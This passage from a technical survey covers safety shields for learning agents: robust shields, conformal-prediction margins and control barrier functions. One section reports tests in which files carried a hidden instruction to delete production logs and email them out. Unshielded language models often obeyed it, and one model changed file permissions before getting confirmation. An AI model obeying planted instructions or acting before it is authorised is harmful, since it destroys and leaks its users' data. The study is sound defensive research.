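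However, a low average rate is not enough, because η is the largest mismatch in any situation the system can enter. Suppose that, in driving recorded under a different policy, the other driver cut in once in a thousand steps on average, but always when the gap ahead of the shielded car was between 10 and 12 metres. The gap was that size in only a thousandth of the recorded steps. A learned policy that tries to hold this gap because it saves fuel will meet a cut-in almost at once, even though the average was correct for the recorded driving.

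### The figure that the error adds to

The bound covers only the increase in risk from model error, so it must be added to a risk bound that holds when the model is right. Some probabilistic shields have no such bound. Heck and colleagues tested a version of the common δ-shields, which evaluate each action separately, on simulated tasks with a perfectly accurate model. In a power-management task with a tolerated violation probability of 1%, the shield let a reward-seeking agent take every action it proposed. The agent's violation probability was 47.9%, the same as with no shield, and a greater rise in risk than any plausible small model error would have caused.

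Their own shields do meet the bound. The construction starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's past choices. It permits a logged choice if even the most dangerous policy the enlarged shield allows would still meet the bound. With this shield, the same agent had a violation probability of 1.0% in the same task.

The reward-seeking agent also reached the limit in other tasks. In a small corridor with a pit, its violation probability was 10.0% under a limit of 10%. An agent that earns reward by taking risks will tend to use all the risk a good shield allows, which leaves no margin for model error. A designer who can accept a total risk of 20% and expects model error to add up to 10 percentage points therefore has to calculate the shield with a limit of 10%. Heck and colleagues set their limit for runs of any length, so the designer would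 also have to add a time limit for Tη/2 to be finite.

Errors can also build up inside the shield's calculation. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) extends the braking shield of the last section to a single machine subject to random disturbances. The shield simulates the backup controller many times, draws a box around the simulated positions at each future step, and checks that every box is safe. If the real position has a probability of at most ε of falling outside each box, the probability that it falls outside at least one box over a plan of T steps can reach (T + 1)ε.

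The paper's experiments used 1,500 simulated runs. By its formula, that many runs support an ε of only about 0.15 for a state described by four numbers at 95% confidence, so the summed error passes 100% at the seventh box. The shielded systems still stayed safe in all the test runs, which suggests that the formula is very cautious, but it then adds little to the case for safety. The guarantee also assumes that the designer knows the distribution of the disturbances, which may be realistic for wind but is usually in doubt for other drivers.

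In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) replace the known model with a neural network trained on experience. Their shield samples possible futures from the network and switches to a backup policy if too many are unsafe. They acknowledge that the method cannot match the guarantees of classical shields. Their proof for learned models uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the L1 distance by the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the true ones. Guaranteeing an L1 distance of at most 0.002 this way requires a divergence of at most 0.000002.

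### Guarding against every model in a set

A designer can include the possible model error in the calculation from the start instead of adding a margin for it at the end. The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do this with an uncertainty set for each state and action, which contains every distribution over next states that fits the intervals estimated from data. The shield then calculates risk as if the worst distribution in each set were the true one.

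The central step is the robust Bellman operator. It takes a table β that lists a risk for each state and returns an updated table:

(Bβ)(s) is 1 if s is unsafe. Otherwise, it is the minimum over actions a of the maximum, over distributions μ in the uncertainty set, of Σ μ(s′) · β(s′).

Under this operator, the agent picks the action that is safest when the opponent responds by shifting as much probability as the intervals allow towards the riskiest next states. The shield needs a table in which applying the operator once more would not raise any entry. Each entry is then an upper limit on the probability of a violation from that state if the agent plays as safely as it can.

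The agent may take more risk than that. It starts with a violation budget equal to the tolerated probability, and each time it acts, it assigns a budget to each possible next state. A state's budget must be at least its entry in the table, and the average of the assigned budgets must not exceed the current budget, even under the worst distribution in the set.

Suppose a car with a risk budget of 0.10 is considering following a truck closely. This would lead either to a tight spot, with a table entry of 0.30, or to open road, with an entry of 0.01. Based on the data, the probability of the tight spot is between 0.1 and 0.2. The worst-case average is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.068, so the shield permits the action. The car can assign the unused risk to the open road, raising the budget there to 0.05 and the average to 0.10. If there were fewer data and the interval reached 0.4, the worst-case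 average would be at least 0.126, and the shield would not permit the action on its own. It might still permit a random mixture of this action and a safer one.

This works because the average budget never rises, whatever the opponent does, and an unsafe state always has a budget of 1. If the system reached an unsafe state with a probability above the starting budget, the average budget would rise above its starting value, which is impossible.

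In the same example, a shield that relies on the best single estimate can allow too much risk. If it estimates the probability of the tight spot at 0.15, the car could take a risk budget of about 0.065 onto the open road, because 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.065 is about 0.10. If the true probability is 0.2, the total risk can reach 0.112. A policy that maximizes reward has an incentive to use the whole budget, so an underestimate anywhere along its route can push it over the limit.

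Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, if the true probabilities lie in the uncertainty sets, every policy that follows the shield's rules meets the safety limit. They also prove, under some technical conditions, that the shield allows every policy that is safe for all distributions in the sets. The budgets seem to be why both results can hold despite the two-room example of Heck and colleagues, in which a shield that leaves every safe policy unchanged must also let through an unsafe policy that takes the disastrous action in both rooms. With budgets, the agent has to divide a total of 1 between the two rooms before entering, for example by assigning 1 to one room and 0 to the other. This gives the shield information about what the agent would have done in the room it did not enter, which is not available from the current run alone.

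A robust shield's guarantee also covers another agent whose behavior changes over time, provided that its probabilities stay within the sets at every step. This is because the imaginary opponent may choose a different distribution each time the same state comes up, and may base the choice on everything that has happened so far. Intervals estimated from data do not by themselves ensure that the probabilities stay within the sets, because the estimate assumes that the agent behaved in one fixed way during sampling.

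The drawback is that the opponent may be worse than any real agent. Suppose the data don't show whether a driver usually turns left or usually turns right. The real driver has one of these habits, but the shield must guard against a driver who turns whichever way is worse at each junction. Sets that link the probabilities across states would rule out such a driver, but finding the best policy for these sets is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known.

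In the experiments described earlier, shields based on the best single estimate often missed the required safety level, while the robust shields met it. Only the Pacman tasks include another agent, a ghost that moves towards Pacman with probability 0.4 and otherwise picks at random among its other moves. The ghost's rule never changes, so data about its past moves remain valid, which is doubtful for real agents. The tests were also too small to confirm that the robust shields stay within the required limits. Even if all 45 evaluation episodes for a setting were free of violations, the true violation probability could be as high as 6.4% at 95% confidence, and the main Pacman task allows only 5%. The failures of the single-estimate shields are informative, but the evidence for the robust shields comes mostly from the proof.

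### A certificate for agents that use software tools

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could sample every state and action in a simulator as often as they liked, but Baheri and Wei start from ordinary logs. Their shield sits between a language model and the software tools it can call, some of which take irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or sending a payment.

A language model's state is the whole transcript of prompts, calls and replies, which is far too large for a finite model. Engineers therefore replace it with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files and whether it is in a protected directory. The certificate then rests on four assumptions:

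- These facts and the chosen action capture everything in the history that affects what happens next.
- Harm is permanent, so an unsafe state stays unsafe.
- A HALT action is always available and hands control safely to a human.
- The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever language model issued it.

The engineers must also list every possible outcome of each action in each state, but they do not need to know the probabilities. The guarantee no longer holds if they leave out a possible outcome, while extra outcomes only make the certificate more cautious.

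The shield estimates the probabilities from the logs and allows for an error of

r = √[(2/n) · ln((2ᵏ − 2) · R / δ)]

in L1 distance. Here n is the number of observations of that state and action, k is the number of listed outcomes, R is the number of state-action pairs with uncertain outcomes, and 1 − δ is the confidence for all of them together. The engineers must fix n before looking at the logs, because how often a logged agent returned to a situation may depend on what happened there earlier. If the logs contain fewer than n observations of a pair, the shield ignores them and allows any probabilities over the listed outcomes. The risk calculation then moves up to r/2 of probability to the most dangerous outcomes at every step, just as in the derivation of Tη/2.

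On a small grid where the true probabilities were known, a shield built from 12,000 logged episodes had a certified risk of 7.2%, while the true risk under the most dangerous permitted policy was 0.9%. Baheri and Wei repeated the whole procedure with 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified risk. But the shield built from 12,000 episodes was so cautious that it forbade about half of the available state-action pairs.

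The more realistic test was a simulated file system, with logs from a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero, so it certified a risk of zero. An adversarial agent then caused harm every time. The robust shield treated actions missing from the logs as completely uncertain and blocked those that could lead to harm, while forbidding only 4.2% of the pairs. This result is impressive, but it depended on the engineers' list of possible outcomes, because the logs did not reveal the hazard.

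Baheri and Wei tested the same shield, without refitting it, on seven controllers. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were small language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each run at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 episodes, 39 of which included a file with a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the shield, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from 0% to 84.7% across controllers. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe.

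Without a shield, the 7-billion-parameter model at its less random setting obeyed the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 attacks. With the shield, it never acted unsafely and completed the task in 55.3% of episodes, the same as before. One of the weaker models completed the task more often with the shield, rising from 3.3% to 38.7% of episodes. It tended to change file permissions before getting confirmation, and when the shield blocked that call and prompted the model again, it went back to get the confirmation.

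These runs support the claim that one certificate can cover many language models. They are weaker evidence that the assumptions would hold outside a file system that the researchers built. A more capable agent might find a way to cause harm that the chosen facts do not capture.

Baheri and Wei can test part of this from the logs, by checking whether the next outcome still depends on the previous state once the current state and action are known. The check caught the error when they deliberately removed the fact recording whether the agent had confirmation, but it can miss errors large enough to matter. With all the facts in place, the largest dependence measured in the file system was an L1 distance of 0.08, well within what chance would produce. If dependence of that size were real, the Tη/2 bound for the ten-step task would add about 40 percentage points to the certified risk.

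The fourth assumption excludes environments that adapt to the agent's identity. A file system deletes a file for anyone with permission, but another agent may treat a cautious partner differently from a bold one. The next section covers this case. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adds that if blocking an action changes what an agent proposes later, logs from runs without a shield may not reveal the risk with one. Baheri and Wei's certificate avoids part of this problem because it covers every policy the shield permits, but it still requires the environment's own responses to stay the same.

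When two such agents share a file system, each is part of the other's environment. The first agent's owner can replace its language model without recomputing that agent's certificate, but the replacement may change how the files behave for the second agent. The second agent's certificate may then be wrong, and its owner may not know about the change.

### How many observations does it take?

In the earlier example of the neighbour that may cut in, the shield's model might contain 100 state-action pairs, each with two possible outcomes. The designer wants to show, with 95% joint confidence, that the probability of a cut-in is at most 0.001 in every pair.

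Baheri and Wei's formula requires an L1 radius of 0.002 and no cut-ins in the data to achieve this. Solving for n gives 2 × ln(4,000) / 0.002², or about 4.1 million observations of each pair. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a Clopper–Pearson interval, computed from the exact probabilities of the possible counts. With one interval per pair and no cut-ins observed, about 8,300 observations of each pair are enough.

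The gap is so large because the L1 radius shrinks as 1/√n whatever the observations, while the Clopper–Pearson limit depends on the observed count and shrinks roughly as 1/n when that count is zero. This advantage is smaller for common outcomes. The table repeats the calculation for other targets, again for 100 pairs at 95% joint confidence with no cut-ins observed.

| Upper limit on a cut-in per step | Added risk over 100 steps, at most | Observations per pair, L1 radius | Observations per pair, Clopper–Pearson |
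|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 41,000 | 825 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 4.1 million | 8,300 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 415 million | 83,000 |

These are observations of one particular situation, not of driving in general. If the situation arises once in a thousand steps and the system takes one step a second, collecting 8,300 observations takes about 96 days. If the other agents then receive a software update, the designer may have to start again.

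Neither method can show that a cut-in is impossible. An agent that cuts in once in 10,000 times has about a 44% chance of never doing so in 8,300 observations. To rule out a move altogether, the designer needs evidence other than counts, such as a physical limit on how fast the other car can accelerate.

### Several shielded agents

Both 2026 methods protect one decision-maker. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list robust shielding of stochastic games (the Markov games introduced earlier) as future work. A single agent can already use their shield by treating the other agents as part of the uncertain environment. It is less clear what to do when several agents have such shields.

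One problem is how to divide the risk among agents. If ten agents each have a violation budget of 1%, the probability that at least one of them reaches an unsafe state can be as high as 10%. The designer could keep the total at 1% by giving each agent a budget of 0.1%, but agents in quiet areas would then have more than they need, and agents in busy areas would have too little. Moving budget between agents during operation would require the shields to communicate how much each had already used.

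The amount of data is another problem. With four agents that each have five actions, every state has 5⁴ = 625 joint actions. If a designer needs 8,300 observations of each joint action, that is more than five million observations of every state. Estimating each agent's behaviour separately would take far fewer, but only if the agents choose independently, which is not the case when they coordinate to avoid collisions.

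## Does the guarantee hold when other agents react to the shielded one?

The bounds in the last section assume that the model's error is fixed. Installing a shield can change that error, because other agents respond to the shielded agent's behaviour. Drivers may pull out in front of a car that always brakes early, and pedestrians may hesitate in front of a robot that takes wide detours. If a designer measured their behaviour before installing the shield, those measurements may no longer be accurate afterwards.

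An absolute certificate still holds when other agents react to the shielded one, provided its model already allows every such reaction. A certificate based on how often agents do things can fail, because their reactions may change those frequencies. This problem is easiest to see in conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to set an error margin with a stated coverage probability.

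### Safety margins from past errors

Suppose a robot predicts the path of a pedestrian. For each recorded run, the designer notes the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment. These distances are the calibration errors. With N recorded runs and a tolerated miss probability α, the margin is the k-th smallest calibration error, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

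With 99 runs and α = 5%, k is 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error. If the next run comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 errors. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the margin.

This argument assumes only exchangeability, which means that reordering the runs, including the new one, does not change their joint probability. Independent runs from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. The predictor does not have to be accurate, because a poor one just produces a wide margin.

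The robot's planner then adds the margin to the distance it must keep from the predicted path. If the pedestrian stays within the margin of that path, the robot is far enough away. If the pedestrian strays further, that is a miss but not necessarily a collision, because the pedestrian may have moved away from the robot.

The 95% is an average over all the data sets the designer might have collected, so coverage can be lower for a particular one. A stricter version guarantees the coverage for the data set actually collected, with a stated confidence. For 1,000 runs, a tolerated miss probability of 10% and 95% confidence, the formula used in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) selects the 939th smallest error, while the basic rule selects the 901st.

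### How a margin makes its own data out of date

Suppose the calibration errors are uniform between 0 and 1 m, so the 95% margin is 0.95 m. The robot now keeps 0.95 m further from everyone and takes wider detours. If people respond by moving less predictably, and the errors become uniform between 0 and 1.5 m, the margin covers only 0.95 / 1.5, or about 63% of runs, instead of the certified 95%. Collecting more data without the margin would not help, because it would only make the 0.95 m estimate more precise.

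The designer can record new runs and calculate a new margin, but the new margin changes the robot's behaviour again, and the other agents may respond again. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) call this an endogenous distribution shift, meaning that the system's own controller changes the data.

Their simulations show that coverage can turn out higher or lower than intended. Vehicles start on a circle and drive to roughly opposite points, each predicting the others' paths and planning around them. In one test, only one of two vehicles used a margin, calibrated once for a tolerated miss rate of 15%. The actual rate was 0.3%, so the margin was much too wide. That vehicle never collided, but in 9.5% of runs it failed to arrive within 30 seconds, sometimes because the two vehicles had blocked each other. In the other test, three vehicles all used margins with a tolerated miss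 rate of 10%, but the actual rate was 40.4%. A miss need not cause a crash, and only 2.3% of those runs ended in a collision.

### Repeating the calibration until it settles

Binny and Dixit repeat the calibration until the margin stops changing. They record a batch of runs, calculate a margin, deploy it, and record another batch under the new margin. They avoid large jumps by setting each new margin to a weighted average of the old margin and the newly calculated one.

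In the pedestrian example, suppose that errors are always uniformly distributed and that the true 95% error is 0.95 m plus half the margin in use. This error is 0.95 m with no margin and 1.425 m with a margin of 0.95 m. The latter matches errors spread between 0 and 1.5 m. If the designer adopts each new margin in full, the successive margins and their true coverage are as follows.

| Margin in use | True 95% error under that margin | True coverage |
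|---|---|---|
| 0.95 m | 1.43 m | 63% |
| 1.43 m | 1.66 m | 81% |
| 1.66 m | 1.78 m | 89% |
| 1.78 m | 1.84 m | 92% |
| 1.90 m (the limit) | 1.90 m | 95% |

The margin approaches 1.9 m, where it matches the errors it causes. Every earlier margin is too small, so the guarantee holds only at convergence.

The sequence settles because each extra metre of margin adds only half a metre of error. If it added a metre or more, the margin would grow without limit. Binny and Dixit's convergence theorem has a condition of this kind. The process converges to a single stable point if the product of two numbers is below 1. The first is how far the distribution of runs moves for a given change in the margin, and the second is how far the calculated margin moves for a given change in that distribution.

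They argue that the second number is at most 1 under mild assumptions. Their case for the first is weaker. They note that a planner's solution changes smoothly with its constraints if its cost function is suitably curved and the constraints do not switch abruptly. But collision avoidance does involve abrupt switches, since a slightly wider margin can make a car pass an obstacle on the right instead of the left. Even if the planner were smooth, the other agents might not respond smoothly.

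In the tests, the process met its stopping rule after four rounds of 250 calibration runs. The best version, which also retrained the predictor in each round, reached the goal without a collision in 97.0% of runs with two vehicles and with three. One-off calibration succeeded in 90.5% of runs with two vehicles and 88.5% with three. The reported improvement of up to 9.6% is relative, and corresponds to 8.5 percentage points in the three-vehicle test. In that test, repeated calibration without retraining succeeded in only 87.5% of runs, slightly below the one-off baseline. The margins of the version without retraining also started to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds, so its apparent stopping point was unstable.

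The miss rates also can't be compared directly with the 15% limit, because the certificate covers whole runs and Binny and Dixit count individual predictions. With two vehicles and no retraining, 12.4% of predictions missed, which is within the limit. But a run with a single bad moment adds only a few misses to that count, so the share of runs with at least one miss could be well above 15%.

Another difficulty is that the method starts with no margin. In the two-vehicle test, driving without a margin led to a collision in 43% of runs, which a designer can accept in a simulator but not on a road.

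### Changing the margin in safe steps

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues start with a margin so wide that it is already known to be safe, then narrow it in steps. Before each step, they allow for the largest change the other agents could make in response.

Let r be the current margin and q the margin calculated from the latest batch of runs. Let κ be an upper limit on how much the prediction errors can change for each metre of change in the margin. The next margin r′ has to satisfy

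r′ ≥ q + κ · |r′ − r|.

When q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ), which lies between the two.

Suppose a pedestrian reacts more strongly the closer a car passes, so that the true 95% error is 1.5 m minus half the margin. At a margin of 2 m, the recorded 95% error is 0.5 m. If the car cut its margin to 0.5 m to match, the 95% error would rise to 1.25 m, and with uniform errors the coverage would be only 38%. With κ = 0.5, the rule gives a margin of (0.5 + 0.5 × 2) / 1.5 = 1 m. The 95% error at that margin is also 1 m, so the certificate still holds.

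If q exceeds r, the margin has to grow by more than the difference, because enlarging it may itself cause larger errors. A solution exists only if κ is below 1.

The guarantee holds after every update, whether or not the process converges, but the confidence level applies to each update separately. At 95% confidence per update, the chance that at least one of 20 certificates is invalid could be large, and the individual 5% chances add up to 100%. To be 95% sure that all 20 are valid, the designer can require 99.75% confidence for each. With 1,000 runs per update, that means selecting the 955th smallest error instead of the 939th.

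#### Where the limit on reactions comes from

Whether the guarantee holds depends on κ, the product of two limits. The first limits how much the agent's planned controls change for each metre of margin, and the second limits how far the other agents' paths move in response to a given change in those controls. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the second limit exists if every agent's motion is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the situation can change an agent's next position only by a proportionate amount.

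The limit can be very loose over long plans. If a difference between two situations can grow by 5% per step, it can grow more than elevenfold in 50 steps. The condition also excludes sharp decisions. If a driver enters a junction only when the gap is at least three seconds, a tiny change in the shielded car's speed can make the driver go instead of wait. One of the paper's motivating examples, a pedestrian deciding whether to cross in front of an accelerating car, is this kind of decision.

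The designer can instead estimate κ from observed reactions, but the guarantee then depends on that estimate, and the data may not include the largest possible reaction.

#### Tests with a pedestrian and with drones

In the paper's first experiment, a simulated pedestrian walked at a steady speed but moved away from an approaching car, and the car's predictor was designed to ignore this reaction. The tolerated miss probability was 10%. With the safe steps, the margin narrowed from its cautious start to about 0.78 (in the simulation's units of distance), and coverage stayed at the target throughout. When the margin was recalibrated without allowing for the reaction, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds, then recovered. A margin of about 0.54, calibrated once on runs in which the pedestrian did not react, also had coverage near zero.

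The second experiment placed one drone among five others. The starting margin was 8 m, and the first batch of errors gave 1.31 m. With κ set to 0.6, the rule set the next margin to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6, or about 3.82 m, and after five updates the margin was about 1.02 m. The drone's reward for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. The margin settled, but the convergence proof does not cover this experiment because it requires κ to be below 1/3.

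The drone experiment provides little evidence about safety, because there were no collisions with any of the methods compared, including those without a valid guarantee. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other five drones, which had learned to avoid collisions in a group where every drone did the same. Those five drones changed their behaviour very little when the shielded drone changed its margin.

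#### Teams that adjust their margins together

κ is easier to find when the designer also controls the other agents. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the method to cooperating robots of several classes, such as ground vehicles and drones. Each class has its own margin, and changing one margin can affect the errors of every class. The robots calculate the new margins by exchanging messages with their neighbours, without a central computer.

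Robots on the same mission influence one another, so their errors are not independent. The method therefore reduces each mission to one error per class. For example, if one of five robots may exceed its margin, the method uses the fourth smallest of their five errors. A hundred missions with five robots each count as 100 observations, not 500.

As in the single-agent method, the guarantee holds after every update. The designer must know a value of κ for each class and a fallback margin that is safe from the start. If no new margin satisfies the rule, the robots return to the fallback.

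In one simulated task, three light and three heavy drones carried a load together, and the margin allowed for errors in the force each drone applied. Cherenson and Panagou derived κ values of about 0.11 for the light drones and 0.32 for the heavy ones from the equations of the drones and their controllers. All reactions measured in paired simulations stayed below these limits. After five updates of 500 missions each, coverage was 99.9% for light drones and 96.1% for heavy ones, against a target of 90%. The margin fell from 1.5 to 0.16 newtons for the light drones, but only to 1.48 for the heavy ones.

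In a second task, ground vehicles and drones had to keep formation while avoiding obstacles. The experiment used 3,000 missions and ten updates, with κ at about 10. The margin can still narrow at this value, but each update closes at most about a tenth of the gap between the current margin and the calculated one. If the calculated margin stayed the same, more than a third of the original gap would remain after all ten updates.

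When Cherenson and Panagou set κ, the allowance for reactions, to zero, coverage fell below the 90% target and fewer robots avoided collisions after the first update. Coverage for the drones also fell below the target when each drone adjusted its own margin without allowing for changes in the others' margins. Two organisations that each recalibrate their own vehicles on the same roads would face a similar problem.

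### Predicting the reaction from data already collected

Both approaches above require a new batch of runs for every change. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses runs recorded under the old policy to estimate how others will behave under a new one. The old runs already contain reactions to many different actions, so the method can reuse them by giving more weight to runs that the new policy would make more likely.

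At each step, the probability of the agent's action under the new policy is divided by its probability under the old one, and the weight of a run is the product of these ratios. If the new policy brakes with probability 0.6 where the old one braked with probability 0.3, each braking action doubles the weight. The formula omits the probabilities of the other agents' actions because they cancel out as long as those agents' rules for choosing actions have not changed, so the designer does not need to know those rules or how strongly the others react.

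But in each situation, the old policy must sometimes have taken each action that the new policy might take. A designer can meet this requirement when tightening a shield to block more actions, as long as the remaining actions are already in the data. Relaxing a shield to allow actions it always blocked does not meet the requirement, because the old runs cannot show how others respond to those actions.

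The weights can also become extreme. In the example above, twelve consecutive braking actions give a run a weight of 2¹², or 4,096, so a few unusual runs can dominate the calculation. If the possible weight of the new run is too large compared with the total weight of the data, the margin becomes infinite and the prediction is useless.

Kuipers and colleagues tested this with three simulated agents that had to spread out over three landmarks. One agent switched to a policy biased towards moving down. The target coverage was 95%, and ordinary conformal prediction fell short by up to 20%. The weighted method met the target until the bias reached 0.2, then fell short by much less than ordinary conformal prediction did. It fell short because it needs the largest weight any plausible future run could have, and a search can only find a lower bound for that weight. Up to 6.6% of the weighted method's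 prediction regions were infinite.

In a second test, with three racing cars and the largest policy change, coverage was 95.5% with the weights and 93.0% without them. The two opponents followed preset lines around the track, so this was a weak test of how other agents' reactions affect coverage.

The guarantee covers one switch to a policy the designer fixed in advance, and only if the largest weight is correct. If the agent then plans with the new prediction regions, its policy changes again and the guarantee no longer applies, because those regions were computed for the previous policy.

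#### Shifts with an outside cause

Other agents may also behave differently for reasons unrelated to the shield, such as heavier traffic or poor visibility. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) train a generative model to produce artificial prediction errors for different conditions. In operation, the system measures the current condition, generates matching errors, and calculates a margin from them. It then widens the margin to allow for the difference between the artificial and real errors.

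In the version they test, the allowance is the furthest that any error may have moved. In the opening example, stretching the errors from 1 m to 1.5 m moves none of them by more than 0.5 m. An allowance of 0.5 m would therefore raise the margin to 1.45 m, which covers the new 95% error of 1.425 m.

The method was tested in a simulated two-lane corridor, where an agent had to avoid two others. The condition it measured was the others' sideways speed. The model was trained on five of ten environments and tested on all ten. With the allowance, the system met its 90% target in every one. Margins from a single old data set, and margins from artificial errors without the allowance, both led to safety violations when the agent planned its whole route in advance. Replanning at every step prevented many of these collisions, even when the prediction regions no longer had the promised coverage.

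Rahaman and colleagues leave for future work the case where other agents react to the shielded agent's behaviour. The allowance would cover such reactions only if the designer already knew how large they could be.

Adaptive conformal prediction avoids this requirement by adjusting the margin during operation, widening it when misses become more frequent and narrowing it when they become rarer. It makes no assumption about how other agents react, but it guarantees coverage only on average over time, as Rahaman et al. and Cherenson and Panagou point out. Average coverage of 95% over 1,000 predictions allows 50 misses, and all 50 could occur at the same busy junction.

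| Method | When the coverage holds | What the designer must know about reactions |
|---|---|---|
| One-off calibration | While the others behave as they did in the data | That the agent's new behaviour does not affect them |
| Repeated calibration (Binny and Dixit) | Only at convergence | That they are weak enough for the process to settle |
| Safe steps (Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues) | After every update, at a stated confidence | An upper limit κ, and a first margin that is already safe |
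| Safe steps for teams (Cherenson and Panagou) | After every update, at a stated confidence | κ for each class, and a safe fallback margin |
| Reweighting (Kuipers and colleagues) | For one switch to a known policy, if the largest weight is correct | That the others keep the same rules, and that the old data contain the new actions |
| Generated errors (Rahaman and colleagues) | While the allowance covers the gap between artificial and real errors | How large they can be, if they occur at all |
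| Adaptive margins | On average over time | Nothing |

### When others learn that the agent always yields

Other agents can also react deliberately. If they learn that a shielded agent always gives way, they have a reason to stop giving way themselves.

Binny and Dixit's two-vehicle experiment shows a mild form of this. When neither vehicle used a margin, both deviated from their ideal paths by 0.12 on average. When one vehicle used the one-off margin, its deviation rose to 0.63 and the other's fell to 0.08, so the cautious vehicle did nearly all the avoiding. The comparison is imperfect because many of the runs without margins ended in collisions. The second vehicle was also only replanning its route around the positions it predicted, and had not learned that its partner was cautious.

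An agent that does learn could change its behaviour much more. Suppose a driver at a junction gains 1 unit by going first if the other car gives way, loses 100 in a collision if it doesn't, and gets 0 by waiting. If an ordinary car gives way 95% of the time, going first is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05 on average, so the driver waits. If a shielded car gives way 99.9% of the time, going first is worth 0.999 − 0.1 = about 0.9, so the driver goes. The driver switches from waiting to going once the chance that the other car fails to give way drops below about 1%.

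Data recorded before the shield was in use might therefore contain no examples of drivers pushing in, so the designer would have no warning. Pushing in becomes routine once drivers understand the shield, because its reliability means they no longer benefit from their old behaviour.

The repairs described above do not cover such learning, because repeated calibration, safe steps and reweighting all assume that the other agents follow fixed rules, or at least respond the same way whenever the same situation arises. A driver who is still learning may behave differently next week even if the shielded car does not change. The choice to push in is also a sharp decision, so there may be no finite κ that bounds it. None of the experiments in these five papers lets another agent learn to exploit the shielded one.

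An absolute shield whose model includes other drivers pushing in would still keep the car safe, but the car might wait at the junction indefinitely. Human drivers discourage pushing in partly by sometimes refusing to give way. A shielded car cannot deter other drivers this way, because the shield would stop it from refusing.

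## Can a shield keep an agent safe among agents that do not cooperate?

A car that always gives way must also be able to do so in time. Whether it can depends on how much its certificate relies on the other driver to help avoid a collision. Control barrier functions make each agent's share of the avoidance explicit, because their safety condition is a sum with one term for each agent. They also suit vehicles better than finite-model shields, since positions and speeds change continuously.

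### How a control barrier function filters an action

A control barrier function is a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive where the system is safe and negative elsewhere. The shield limits how fast h may fall. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard definition: in every safe state, the machine must have an available action that satisfies a limit on the rate of change of h. In its simplest form, the limit is

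dh/dt ≥ −α · h,

where α is a positive number. If the shield enforces this at all times, h(t) is at least h(0) · e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. At the edge of the safe set, where h is zero, the condition doesn't let h fall at all.

Suppose a robot that can set its speed directly is driving towards a wall. Let h be its distance to the wall in metres, and let α be 0.5 per second. The robot may then approach at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 metres away, but at no more than 1 m/s when it is 2 metres away. If the policy proposes 3 m/s at 4 metres, the shield reduces the speed to 2 m/s.

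With several obstacles and directions of travel, the shield solves a small optimisation problem. Among all the actions that satisfy the condition for every obstacle, it finds the one closest to the proposed action u*:

minimise ‖u − u*‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h for each h.

For many machines the condition is linear in the action, so the filter only has to solve a quadratic program, which a computer can do many times a second. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory of small robots that researchers can program remotely. The laboratory applies such a filter to every robot more than 30 times a second, and in one demonstration ten robots swap positions while the filter is running.

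A car cannot set its speed directly, so distance alone is not a valid barrier function for it. At 30 m/s and one metre from a wall, the distance is still positive, but no braking can prevent a collision. The function must also account for speed and braking power. Garg and colleagues add that finding a valid h for an arbitrary machine is not trivial, and that the filter picks the best action only for the present moment, without accounting for later consequences.

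### How two agents share the work

When two agents might collide, h depends on both of their states, and its rate of change has two parts:

dh/dt = (part due to agent 1) + (part due to agent 2) ≥ −α · h.

Agent 1's shield controls only the first part. A simple solution gives each agent half of the permitted decrease, so that each keeps its own part above −αh/2. If both do this, the sum satisfies the condition, and neither has to know what the other will do.

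Suppose two robots face each other with 4 metres to spare and α is 0.5 per second. Each may approach at up to 1 m/s. If the second approaches at 3 m/s instead, the distance shrinks at 4 m/s, twice the permitted rate, even though the first robot has kept to its half.

The shares don't have to be equal. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, design barrier conditions for teams that mix agile and cumbersome robots, and demonstrate them on four real robots of two types. In one version, a robot doesn't know its neighbours' dynamics in advance and estimates the parameters itself. The robot can then work out what a neighbour can do, but it still doesn't know whether the neighbour will do its share.

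For agents that control their acceleration, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, use a safe set in which

closing speed ≤ √(2 · (a₁ + a₂) · (d − dₛ)).

Here d is the distance between the agents, dₛ is the distance they must keep, and a₁ and a₂ are their maximum accelerations. The barrier function h is the right-hand side minus the left. The proof relies on both agents through the sum a₁ + a₂, which includes the other agent's braking as well as the shielded agent's own.

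#### Two vehicles head-on

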